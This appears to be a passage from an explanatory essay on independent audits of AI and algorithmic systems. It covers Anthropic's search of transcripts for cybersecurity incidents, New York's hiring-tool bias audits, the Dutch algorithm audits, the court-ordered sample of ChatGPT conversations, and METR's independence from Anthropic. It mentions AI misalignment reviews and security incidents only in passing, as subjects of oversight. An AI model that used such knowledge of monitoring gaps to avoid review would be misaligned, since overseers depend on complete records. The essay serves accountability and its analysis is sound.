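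Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident. The first search had overlooked a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while assembling material for METR. Missing these transcripts weakened the search in the same way that a gap in the lender's decision log would weaken an audit.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding all four is encouraging but weak evidence that the search was thorough. Even if the four were a random sample of all such incidents, a search that catches only 47% of them would have about a 5% chance of catching all four (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05).

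### Hiring tools in New York and government algorithms in the Netherlands

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a much simpler kind of audit. An employer that uses an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check it for bias and must publish a summary. The audit remains valid for a year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

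impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool selects 150 of 600 men and 80 of 400 women. The selection rates are 25% and 20%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate.

The formula is clear and anyone with the data can repeat the calculation, but the law sets no minimum ratio and the rules require no margin of error. If only 10 women had applied and the tool had selected two, the ratio would also be 0.8, and selecting one fewer woman would have halved it. The auditor also doesn't check whether the tool chose suitable people, so a tool that picked applicants at random would do very well.

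The data normally come from real use of the tool and may combine records from several employers. An employer can rely on an audit of combined data if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The published ratio may therefore be based mostly on applicants to other companies. If there is too little historical data, the auditor can use test data but must explain why.

The law also depends on employers recognising that it applies to them. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced it. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's information line, and staff misdirected three quarters of them. Complaints were therefore a poor measure of how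 often employers broke the law.

In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit examined the controls as well as the results of nine government algorithms. Three met all its basic requirements. The other six had shortcomings that exposed the government to risks such as bias, data leaks and poor control over how the algorithm performed.

These findings apply to the nine algorithms and don't show how many government algorithms are deficient. The Court chose the nine deliberately, and even in a random sample, six failures in nine would give a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate of about 30% to 93%. A failed requirement also doesn't show how many people received a wrong decision.

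### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

Courts can order access that few auditors get. News publishers and authors are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in New York, and the parties dispute, among other things, how often ChatGPT reproduces the plaintiffs' work. In November 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

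The sample came from conversations held between December 2022 and November 2024. Its size makes it useful for measuring rare events. If one conversation in 100,000 reproduced a protected article, a random sample of 20 million would contain about 200 of them, enough to estimate the rate to within about 14%. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. That could still leave up to 2,000 relevant conversations, and calculating a rate requires the irrelevant ones too.

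OpenAI proposed that it search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. This would have exposed far fewer users, but the publishers would have depended on OpenAI's search terms to find every case. Even with the full sample, the publishers' experts have to rely on software, because reading 20 million conversations at one minute each would take about 333,000 hours. But they can choose and test that software themselves.

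The users whose conversations are in the sample are not parties to the case. Removing names and account details helps protect them, but someone who describes an illness, an employer and a small town may still be recognisable. The courts judged that de-identification, a confidentiality order and the reduction from tens of billions of stored conversations to 20 million gave users enough protection. An earlier order was more intrusive in one respect, because it made OpenAI keep conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI's general duty to keep them ended in September 2025.

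### Records, fresh tests and the company's word

The four cases in the table differ in what the auditors or experts could check for themselves.

| Case | Checked from records | Checked with fresh tests | Taken on the company's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Mythos 5, June 2026 | Trends from earlier models | 38 software tasks | Some information about capabilities |
| METR on misalignment, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Nothing | That the report describes the evidence accurately and omits nothing important |
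| New York bias audits | Selections or scores from real use | Only if historical data are insufficient | That the data are complete |
| ChatGPT litigation | 20 million conversations | Not part of this sample | That OpenAI drew the sample correctly and removed only identifying details |

The New York auditor can reach a firm number because the claim is narrow and the records bear directly on it. METR's October reviewers had to answer a much harder question and had no records of their own to compare with Anthropic's account. In all four cases, the audited company supplied at least some of the evidence, so an independent list of what should exist would help. The lender's intake register serves this purpose, but there is no comparable public list of a frontier company's models, training runs or safety incidents.

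### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Readers who can't see the evidence behind an audit have to trust the auditor. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no power that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges notes that accounting rules would generally treat having lived with or dated the people under audit as a conflict of interest.

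METR's published criticism counts against the idea that it simply endorses what Anthropic says. Its October review was severe, although Anthropic could have vetoed it. But the objection about power remains, because Anthropic invited METR in and could withdraw the invitation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, though a bank can't send its supervisor away.

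In October 2026, the Japanese editor Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors, along with company computers and office space. The arrangement is also more independent than before, because Anthropic has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. With this access, they should find things that someone reading only reports would miss, though working alongside the people they assess may make it harder to stay detached.

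Lawmakers have tried to protect auditors' independence with rules. New York bars auditors who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The audit firm must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous twelve months, must not audit it for more than ten years in a row, and must not accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform must give the firm access to relevant data and premises, and the firm must explain any point it could not examine or reach a conclusion on.

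Under both laws, the audited company can choose its auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. At their third level and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.
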